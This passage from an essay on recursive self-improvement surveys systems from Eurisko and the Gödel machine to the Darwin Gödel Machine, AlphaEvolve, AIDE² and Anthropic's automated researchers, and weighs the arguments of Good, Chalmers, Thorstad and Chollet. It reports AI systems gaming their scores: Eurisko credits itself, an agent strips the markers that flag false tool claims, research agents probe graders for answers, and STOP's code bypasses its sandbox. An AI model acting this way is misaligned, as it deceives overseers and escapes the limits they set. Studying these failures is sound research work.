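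In 1981 Lenat used his program Eurisko to design a fleet for a national tournament of a space-battle game, and won. The organisers changed the game's rules, and he won again in 1982. Lenat had chosen the subject and sifted through the program's output between runs, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit. Some of Eurisko's new rules helped it find further rules, but others exploited the scoring system. One rule reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable. Lenat had to prevent the program from modifying part of its code.

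Eurisko's discoveries tapered off in one subject after another unless Lenat stepped in. He and John Seely Brown later offered an explanation for AM's early success that also accounts for the stalling. AM represented mathematical concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, and a small change to such a program often produced another meaningful concept. As the concepts became more complicated, random changes mostly produced nonsense. Lenat decided that a program needed far more background knowledge before it could learn much on its own. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand.

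In 2003, the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a different way to avoid bad changes, a program called the Gödel machine that rewrites itself only when it can prove the rewrite would help. It starts with a formal description of its own code, its hardware, its surroundings and a goal that its designer has chosen. One part pursues the goal. Another part searches for a proof that some rewrite would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone and continuing to search, and makes the change when it finds one. The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, so in principle it could become better at improving itself.

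Nobody knows whether the gains would level off, because nobody has built a Gödel machine that does useful work. Schlak explains that the proofs are very hard to construct. To prove that a new training method will produce a better language model, the machine would have to derive in advance the result of training on trillions of word fragments, and no theory comes close to making that possible. Later systems therefore replaced proof with testing, as Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. These systems try a change and keep it if the score goes up. Testing is practical but brings back Lenat's problem with rules that scored well without being useful.

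### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) begins with a short program called an improver. The improver takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts the language model GPT-4 for several better versions, and returns the highest-scoring one. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to improve, and scored each new improver by how well it improved other programs. GPT-4 came up with several established search methods, including an evolutionary one that makes new candidates from old ones.

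The new improver produced significantly better programs than the original on a small set of tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng count this among the four fair tests of an improver but label the result "mixed". The researchers who ran the test chose the tasks and the scoring. They didn't consider it full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4 itself stayed the same. The loop ran for too few rounds to show where the gains would end. When the researchers tried it with the weaker GPT-3.5, the improver got worse over successive rounds. A seed AI can be modest, but below some level of ability its changes may do more harm than good. Well under 1% of the generated code also bypassed the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it.

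The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the idea to a complete coding agent. It keeps an archive of every version that still works. In each round it picks a version, favouring those with high scores and few descendants, and shows it a record of a task it failed. That version then proposes a change to its own code and makes it. The resulting agent attempts a set of coding problems and joins the archive. Weaker versions stay in the archive because some later have strong descendants.

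Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, rose from 20% to 50%. The agent had given itself better tools for viewing and editing files, and had started to generate several solutions and choose among them. The researchers chose the underlying model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the benchmark and the procedure for managing the archive, and all three stayed the same. They reasoned that an agent that got better at fixing other people's code should also get better at modifying its own. To check, they did another run in which the original agent made all the changes, and that run ended with a lower score. This is decent evidence that it helps to let the improver change, but it isn't a swap test, because the improvers in the two runs were soon working on different agents.

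Eighty rounds are too few to tell where the score would level off, although an unchanging model presumably sets a limit. The Darwin Gödel Machine also produced a cheat similar to Lenat's cheating rule. When the researchers asked it to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have run tools, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect the false claims.

### AI that improves other parts of AI development

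AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works on programs other than itself. People supply a program and code that scores it. Google's Gemini models propose edits, the scoring code tests them, and the best results go into a pool that the models draw on when they propose more edits.

Google used AlphaEvolve on its own systems. It found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which made that operation 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. It also devised a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and it simplified a circuit in one of the company's AI chips. Chen, Wang and Qu call this the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development.

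AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and helps to train the next Gemini, which creates a feedback loop, though a weak one so far. Shortening a training run by 1% improves the next AlphaEvolve only if Google uses the saved computing time to build a better model, and then only slightly. DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said the feedback takes months. It didn't test whether a version of AlphaEvolve that had benefited from its own discoveries was better at making new ones. Each particular gain also has a limit, because a chip can do only so many multiplications a second, however efficiently the program arranges them.

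Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, built a much smaller loop called autoresearch in early 2026. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, a person writes a text file describing what to explore, then walks away. An AI agent edits the program that trains a small language model, trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks how well it predicts text. The agent keeps the change if the result is better and undoes it otherwise. The loop can run about a hundred experiments in a night.

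Fortune (2026) reported that in one two-day run, the agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Together, the changes cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy then revised the text file to suggest that the agent look for ideas in a related project, and a second round brought the time down to 1.65 hours. Some of the changes in that round altered the network's design, so the agent was doing more than adjusting settings. The second gain, about 8%, was a little smaller than the first, but two rounds are too few to establish a trend.

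Autoresearch fails the test in *MetaRSI / RSI2* because the agent was training a different, much weaker model, while its own weights and scaffold never changed. By the seven-hundredth experiment, the agent was no better at research than in the first, apart from anything it could learn from the record of earlier attempts.

### AIDE² and the ignition test

The company Weco AI came closer to testing the full definition with AIDE², which Srikanth and colleagues describe. In its inner loop, a research agent tries to raise the score of a piece of code within a fixed budget. In its outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's scaffold and tests the new version on a set of AI research tasks. The outer agent keeps the rewrite if the new version scores higher on data that the research agent never sees.

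Over eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, the result of two years of human work, scored 0.749. The original research agent always built on its best solution so far, while the final one alternated between five styles of approach, which made it less likely to get stuck. The final agent also worked from a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history. This made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for trying things. Weco chose the tasks, the budgets and the rule for accepting changes. These stayed fixed throughout the run, as did the language models, which were Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer loop and Gemini 3 Flash in the inner one.

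Seven accepted rewrites are weaker evidence than they appear, because test scores are noisy and a useless change will sometimes set a new record by luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that a loop that tried 99 useless changes would accept about four on average, if the errors in the scores were independent. Weco's two other full runs accepted two and four rewrites. Better evidence comes from four benchmarks that weren't used to choose the rewrites. The final agent matched or beat Weco's production agent on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the selection set.

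Srikanth and colleagues also measured how often the agents gamed their scores. They asked the agents to speed up small programs for graphics chips, then used those programs in training real models to see whether the speed-up persisted. The original agent gamed its score in 55% of cases and Weco's production agent in 39%, while the final agent still did so in 32%. The decline from the original agent to the final one is encouraging, because a process that selects for high scores could easily have made agents cheat more. But there were only 38 cases, so the final agent and the production agent differed by just three.

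During those eight days, Weco's production agent proposed every rewrite, so the research agent wasn't improving itself. Weco therefore ran what it calls an ignition test, to see whether a self-improved agent could run the outer loop better than the production agent. All six runs began with the version of the research agent accepted at step 47. In three of them, that version proposed the rewrites, and in the other three the production agent did. After 50 steps, the average grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively.

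The self-improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the production agent, so it may have been the faster improver. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because three runs on each side are too few. A decisive comparison would have taken many more runs, which they judged too expensive. Both averages were close to the 0.778 the original run had reached, which may mean the gains were levelling off for this combination of models and tasks.

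## From a better designer to an intelligence explosion

The self-improving systems researchers have built so far ran for a limited number of rounds, and the gains in several seemed to level off. The classic argument for an intelligence explosion is about what far more capable machines would do over many rounds, and it relies mostly on reasoning.

### Good's argument

Good needed only a few sentences in 1965. Written out as premises and a conclusion, they come to this:

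1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first line is a definition, and the second is hard to dispute. The third is nearly as hard to dispute, except that Good compared the machine with individual people ("any man however clever"), while an AI company has a large staff who divide the work among themselves. A machine could be better at design than each employee and still be worse at it than the company.

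Suppose the machine can also design something better than the best machine the company could design. The company designed the machine itself, so the machine can design something better than itself. This gives one new generation. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, but he didn't discuss the later generations. As Ord points out, Good only implied that the process can repeat.

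Even an endless series of improvements may not produce an intelligence explosion. Suppose the second machine is 10% more intelligent than the first, the third is 5% more intelligent than the second, the next gain is 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever 22% more intelligent than the first. The computer scientist Toby Walsh made this point with a similar example in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky wrote that the key issue in Good's thesis is the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more intelligence a machine gets by using its intelligence to improve itself.

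### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in most of what Good had left out. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion, each of which holds only if no "defeater" gets in the way:

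1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or an effective ban would be a defeater. If machines turned out to be unable to design better machines, the argument would be wrong, but that inability would not count as a defeater.

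Chalmers supported the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people who can plan ahead should be able to produce it much faster. The second premise relies on an extendible method, meaning one that developers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make them more intelligent. Simulating a human brain isn't clearly extendible either, since a more accurate simulation is only more like the original. Machine learning looks more promising, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

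The record of language models supports this so far, but there might be a limit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a hypothetical "abstraction barrier", which would confine systems trained mainly on human work to the concepts people already have. Reinforcement learning offers a way past such a barrier in fields where a computer can check the answers, because it rewards whatever works, even if no human has thought of it.

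*The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, quotes a different complaint of his, that believers in the singularity confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. He gave Chalmers's remark about better learning algorithms as an example. It is a poor example, because people can improve those algorithms, and the second premise doesn't say who has to. The complaint is much more serious for the third premise, where the machines do the designing.

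### The proportionality thesis

The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. According to this thesis, an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine that is *δ* times as intelligent as they are. By the thesis, it is at least *δ* times as good at designing machines, so it can build one at least *δ* times as intelligent as itself, which can do the same again. After *n* generations,

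*I*ₙ ≥ *δ*ⁿ × *I*₀

where *I*₀ is human intelligence and *I*ₙ is the intelligence of the *n*th machine. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, it takes 49 generations to reach a hundred times human intelligence. If each is twice as intelligent, it takes seven.

Under this formula, an intelligence explosion requires either large steps or short generations. With 10% steps and a generation time of one year, the hundredfold increase takes 49 years. Chalmers reached "soon after" by adding that the machines would run on much faster hardware than the brain.

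Chalmers's argument needs the thesis to hold only for some kind of system that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. But he gave little evidence even for that. He wrote that a 10% increase in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10%. His example was Turing, who designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance, even though Chalmers considered the difference between them relatively small.

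David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when easy ideas were still available, so it is weak evidence about the fortieth generation of self-improving machines. He also objects that it treats intelligence and the ability to design as the same thing. Thorstad thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent machines. It is also unclear whether Turing's machines could design anything. These objections seem to show that the example gives the thesis hardly any support, but they don't show that the thesis is false. The experiments with self-improving agents are too short to settle the question.

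### What could get in the way

Chalmers divided the possible obstacles into structural obstacles, correlation obstacles and defeaters. A structural obstacle would keep the ability to design intelligence from building on itself. Human intelligence might already be close to the maximum, though he thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the limit. People might not be clever enough to create anything cleverer than themselves. Each gain might also lead to a smaller one, which he considered perhaps the most serious structural obstacle.

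He also considered local maxima, designs that every small change makes worse even though much better designs exist. He thought these unlikely to be a lasting problem, because a mind can vary in an enormous number of ways and a designer can jump to a very different design without passing through the intermediate ones.

Some defeaters are situational, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources. Chalmers noted that most feedback loops in nature lose momentum because they run short of something, often energy. Other defeaters are motivational. People might not want to build AI+, or governments might prevent them. An AI+ might also refuse to build its successor, because people had designed it to refuse or because it realised that a successor would not serve its interests.

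Chalmers considered motivational defeaters the most likely kind. However, when he discussed them with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to stop AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Lack of interest seems a less likely defeater now than it did in 2010, because leading companies openly aim to automate AI research. Active prevention and refusal by the machines are still possible.

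### Starting with something less impressive

Good assumed a far more capable machine than his argument required. A machine can help to design better AI without surpassing every human at law, medicine and poetry. It doesn't even have to surpass anyone at AI research, as long as people keep working alongside it. In a 1959 lecture, Good had set a looser condition, that the first machine be "good enough" to design a better one.

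Suppose a company's researchers would need twelve months to build their next model alone. A modest AI writes some of their test code and saves them a month. The new model is better at this kind of work, so it saves them two months on the model after that. Neither AI is as good a designer as the researchers, but the researchers and the AI together are better than the researchers alone, so Good's reasoning can begin with the team.

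The drawback of this lower starting point is that the AI adds only speed at this stage, since the researchers could eventually have built the next model themselves. Their own abilities also stay about the same. If the AI can do half the work, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the team's pace. For the acceleration to continue, the AI has to take over more of the work and at some point do things the researchers couldn't have done themselves.

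Chalmers mentioned that the process might start with a system far below human level, but he wasn't sure that any such system could set it off. His clearest example of something that could create greater intelligence was people. His doubt is reasonable for a weak system that must work alone, but much less reasonable for one that works with a company's research staff.

### Is intelligence a single quantity?

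The proportionality thesis makes sense only if one machine can be 10% more intelligent than another, and nobody knows how to measure that. Chalmers acknowledged that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on another. For example, if four generations of machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on a test, their scores grow exponentially, but on a base-2 logarithmic scale the same scores become 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is linear growth. Chalmers restricted the argument to measures that match our intuitions about intelligence. That helps near the human level, but people have few useful intuitions about a machine that surpasses them as far as they surpass mice.

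*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) rejects the idea that all intelligent beings can be ranked, even roughly, from less to more intelligent. It predicts that very capable AI systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious, and argues that such failures don't by themselves show a lack of general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that an AI has broad abilities.

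If this is right, phrases such as "twice as intelligent" have no clear meaning, but the argument doesn't need them. Chalmers restated it using a capacity *G* that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with still more. Programming ability is one candidate. Any other capacity *H* that rises with *G* will then explode too. Some capacities might not, and Chalmers thought the ability to do science was more likely to rise with *G* than the capacity to be happy.

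For a modest general AI, the natural choice for *G* is skill at AI research. A machine with extraordinary research skill might be hopeless at medicine. But Chalmers noted that a machine with *G* need not have *H* itself, because a good enough designer could build a different machine that does. An AI researcher that knows no medicine could in principle create an AI doctor, provided it had medical data and some way to tell good treatment from bad. So uneven abilities don't rule out an explosion, although they make it harder to predict which abilities would be part of it.

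### Thorstad on growth

Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that they would then improve so fast for so long. In the model from Bostrom's 2014 book, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks claims like this need extraordinary evidence.

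He gives the example of a well-known model from 1960 that fitted past population growth well and predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. But growth slowed, and there are now a little over eight billion people.

Thorstad also expects AI research to become harder. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish near the surface are caught first and each later catch takes longer. He thinks the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so AI researchers would face it as much as human ones. Physical limits would also slow progress, and a single bottleneck would be enough to hold up the whole process.

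But even if each discovery takes more effort, as in the pond analogy, progress doesn't have to slow if the number of AI researchers grows quickly enough. That number grows faster than the difficulty if the returns to research effort (*r*) are above 1. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that automation could raise research output by far more than the growing difficulty reduces it, so the difficulty might slow progress only slightly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also finds that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

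Thorstad's last general objection is that performance has risen much more slowly than computing power. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, which found that exponential growth in compute produced only linear gains. But the study measured chess and Go performance in Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and 800 points about a hundred to one. A program whose rating rises steadily therefore makes linear progress in Elo but exponential progress in its odds against any fixed opponent. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizons, introduced the following year, come close, although spending on compute was also growing exponentially.

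His criticism of Bostrom is harder to answer. Bostrom's model uses the equation

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is design effort, adjusted for quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Once the machine does the designing, optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom got growth to infinity in finite time by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a machine twice as intelligent needs half as much effort for the next unit.

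He based this assumption partly on Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If capacity doubles every 18 months with constant effort, each unit of capacity must be getting easier to add. Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant. Research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept up the pace by spending far more on research. He adds that a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't make a computer twice as intelligent.

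Bostrom had other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. One was that an AI could quickly absorb a huge amount of knowledge, such as the contents of the Library of Congress. Thorstad agrees that more data makes an AI better but sees no reason why it would suddenly become superintelligent, since humanity already has the library. Another was that a single clever insight in software might be enough. Thorstad says this merely restates the hope that an intelligence explosion will happen.

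Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson replied to such criticism in 2025 with *Rebooting the Singularity*. They argue that a weak version of the hypothesis has much better support than the strong version and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also use data on progress in machine learning to defend the strong version. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* is more cautious. It calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change AI abilities enough to matter for safety.

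Thorstad seems to have a strong case against intelligence growing without limit, but a much weaker one against a few years of unusually rapid progress. The possibility of such rapid progress is enough for the modest-start argument to matter.

### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, objected to the whole idea of a mind that improves itself. In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", he argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. As examples, he said that children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, don't develop human intelligence, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He concluded that general intelligence does not exist, and cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to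 which no problem-solving method beats chance when its results are averaged over all possible problems.

Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works.) The theorem is true, he wrote, but the real world contains only a small and orderly portion of all possible problems. He illustrated this with a biased coin. One program always gives heads a 73% chance. Another follows a rule devised in the eighteenth century. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a chance of

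(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

The first program does best if the coin really comes up heads 73% of the time. The second does almost as well after a few hundred tosses, and it also works for a coin that comes up heads 7% of the time. A person is more general still, and would notice if heads and tails alternated. Although none of them can predict a fair coin, some are more general than others in a world full of patterns.

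Yudkowsky replied similarly to the octopus example. People can drive cars and fly planes, although they did not evolve to do either, and he expected that they could learn to operate an octopus-like robot from a console. As for culture, human Go players learn from earlier masters, but the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed them all after three days of playing against itself.

The coin example is a good reply to the theorem. AlphaGo Zero is a weaker reply on culture, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and the program could play millions of games without leaving the computer. An AI that studies medicine or economics cannot replace real-world evidence in this way. Language models have since provided evidence for both sides. They depend on vast amounts of human writing, much as Chollet's view would suggest, but they are far less specialised than the Go programs and image classifiers he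 had in mind.

In an interview published as AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet also described science as a self-improving system whose progress isn't exploding, even though it keeps producing better tools for doing science. The number of published papers has grown enormously, but he sees this as a measure of the resources that science consumes. He argued that when one part of such a system improves, another part holds it back, so exponentially growing effort has produced roughly linear progress.

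There are many other loops like this. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of teachers, who learn from other teachers without any runaway growth in the quality of teaching. These cases are a good reason not to assume that every feedback loop leads to an explosion. But scientific discoveries add to the number of scientists only slowly and indirectly, since each new scientist takes decades to raise and educate. A discovery that halves the cost of running an AI researcher can double their number almost immediately. AI research is therefore a different kind of loop from human science, though Chollet's point about the parts that fail to keep up still applies.

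### A million researchers or one genius

Quantity, speed and cleverness are different advantages. Suppose a company could have a million copies of an average AI researcher, one average researcher who runs a million times faster, or one who is far cleverer than any human.

The copies could work through a long list of separate tasks very quickly, but at first they would all have the same ideas. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini argued that copies of one talented engineer could retrain and come up with new ideas, while a company that hires different people has to accept weaker candidates as it hires more. A critic answered that a few copies might work well, but a large software company full of them would have all the original engineer's blind spots. That worry is serious for a million copies, which would also struggle with problems that have to be thought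 through one step at a time.

The fast researcher has no trouble with such problems and could do ten years of thinking in about five minutes. But an hour-long experiment would feel like more than a century of waiting. The researcher is also no cleverer than before, so a problem beyond their understanding might remain so. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter explored this distinction between speed and intelligence in "Can Intelligence Explode?", a 2012 response to Chalmers. If a simulated society and its environment sped up together, its members would notice nothing unusual, even if the change astonished people outside the simulation.

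Chalmers also treated speed and intelligence as independent, and described an explosion of speed alone. If machines need two years of their own thinking time to double their speed, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so in theory the speed becomes infinite by then. Physical limits would interrupt the process well before that, as would any experiment that can't be sped up.

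A far cleverer researcher might find solutions that other researchers wouldn't recognise. MIRI's reply to Chollet gives the example of showing someone in 1517 the design of an air conditioner. That person couldn't have told that it would cool a house without knowing how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. But people worked this out over the next few centuries with much the same brains, so more researchers and more time can partly substitute for cleverness, though nobody knows how far.

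In Good's argument, each machine has to be cleverer than the last, because it has to be a better designer. In many recent models, gains in algorithmic efficiency instead add more AI researchers without making them cleverer. Ord calls this a labour explosion and says it leaves a real gap in the theory, although he regards such models as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could work on intelligence as well as efficiency.

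The modest-start argument can begin with any of the three, because at first it requires only that more AI research gets done each month. But AI will get far beyond human level only if some of that research produces smarter AI, and extra copies alone don't guarantee that. If none of the research does, the company ends up with a huge, fast workforce of roughly human ability. Chalmers thought that even a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

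## How much AI research AI can already do

According to premise 2, AI can do the work of improving AI. That work consists of several jobs. Suppose a model is bad at long calculations. A researcher has to decide that the problem is worth fixing, guess that the training data contains too few examples, write code to generate more, train one small model with them and another without, find out why a run crashed, and decide what to try next if the result is disappointing. AI is now very good at some of these jobs and still poor at others.

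OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) divides research more finely, into six phases taken from the research organisation Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Between January and August, OpenAI's researchers increased their use of AI agents for every kind of work, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of what the agents wrote.

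Most of the detailed evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. They can see how their own researchers work, which outsiders mostly can't, but they also sell the models they are measuring.

### Writing code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage in early 2025. People typed only part of the rest, which in Anthropic's count also includes automatically generated files. Engineers still tell Claude what the code should do, and they review the result.

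In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A 500-line program may do no more than a 100-line one, and it takes longer to review. Engineers also use Claude for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic says it wouldn't have happened without AI, so the fixes didn't save the company four years of labour.

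Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, although staff don't all agree. A separate Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the code. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past the company's engineers and caused failures of the claude.ai website.

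### Running an experiment that someone else has specified

AI does best when a person sets the goal and a computer can measure the result. For example, Anthropic has every new model speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

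The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as the speed-up of a real training run. Engineers have spent years optimising real training code, and AlphaEvolve's improvements to Google's code shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Comparing the speed-ups different models achieved is more informative, because they all started from the same program.

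Models have also become good at repeating other people's experiments. The CORE-Bench benchmark tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results when given the code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly perfect scores fifteen months later.

Inside a company, AI agents' success varies a lot by task. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers how often the company's agents finish a task without human help. OpenAI put the rate at 79% for monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

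### Debugging

When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude went through the running jobs, changed one setting at a time, and found that an obscure debugging option was causing the crashes. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days.

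This success could be an exception, but Anthropic also reports success rates. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and the mix of tasks may have changed over that period.

OpenAI has some evidence that agents help with debugging that doesn't depend on an AI judge. Several of its teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also declined. Researchers would presumably have kept asking their colleagues if the agents' answers had been useless. Agents still fail at some debugging that OpenAI's experienced researchers can do, as GPT-6's results showed.

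### Choosing the next step

Researchers spend much of their day on small decisions about what to try next. To test Claude on these decisions, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had gone in an unhelpful direction. Anthropic gave various models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

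Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researcher did badly, so these figures probably overstate how often the models would beat the researcher in general.

Anthropic therefore ran the test again on 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. Put together, the two results allow a rough calculation. If *p* is the share of a researcher's decisions that are of the weak kind, the best model's overall chance of making the better choice is

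0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*)

This reaches one half only when *p* is about 0.68. So the model would choose better than the researchers overall only if more than two thirds of their decisions were poor, which seems unlikely at a leading AI company.

The rise from 51% to 64% is a better sign of progress because both models were tested on the same moments. But there were only 129 moments, so each percentage could easily be off by eight points.

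### Nine automated researchers

Anthropic also tried giving AI a whole research problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a team of AI agents that proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and decided what to do next.

The problem came from AI safety. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, and some of their feedback will be wrong. The researchers imitated this with two small language models. A weak "teacher" with half a billion weights labelled one of each pair of chat answers as better, often wrongly, and a stronger "student" with four billion weights had to learn from these labels. The aim was to find a training method that made the student much more accurate than its teacher.

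They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best accuracy is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the best accuracy is 80%. A student with 70% accuracy has recovered half the gap, so its method scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. They then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work, each in its own sandbox. The agents could share findings on a forum, copy each other's code, and send predictions to a server for scoring, with no limit on submissions. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents' best method scored 0.97. The project cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

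Some of the agents' methods were simple. One method, which scored 0.75, trained the student on only the half of the training examples whose labels looked most trustworthy, based partly on whether similar examples had the same label.

People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and had given each agent a vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each example got. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and did much worse, though they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers. The agents also did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps instead of letting them plan their own work, because they rushed into full experiments without running small tests first.

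The comparison with people was uneven, because two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of what the agents spent, and they were adjusting existing methods rather than inventing new ones. A bigger problem is that the agents could check their scores without limit. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same model from many random starting points, kept whichever version scored best, and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out some of the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that the researchers hadn't predicted these tricks but detected and disqualified such entries. Even so, an agent that doesn't cheat will tend to find methods that suit one particular test if it can check its score hundreds of times.

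The agents' best method also worked on other data, though how well depended on the task. It scored 0.94 on judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging computer code, where the best human-tuned method did about half as well. The second method tested scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse.

The researchers then applied one of the agents' ideas to Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, using Anthropic's own training systems. The model improved by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this idea the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the researchers have apparently not tested the one that scored 0.97 at that scale. They suspect they did a poor job of drawing out the large model's existing knowledge. One failed trial of one idea doesn't settle whether the agents'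 work can transfer, but so far there is no evidence that it does.

### Choosing the problem, and whether "research taste" matters

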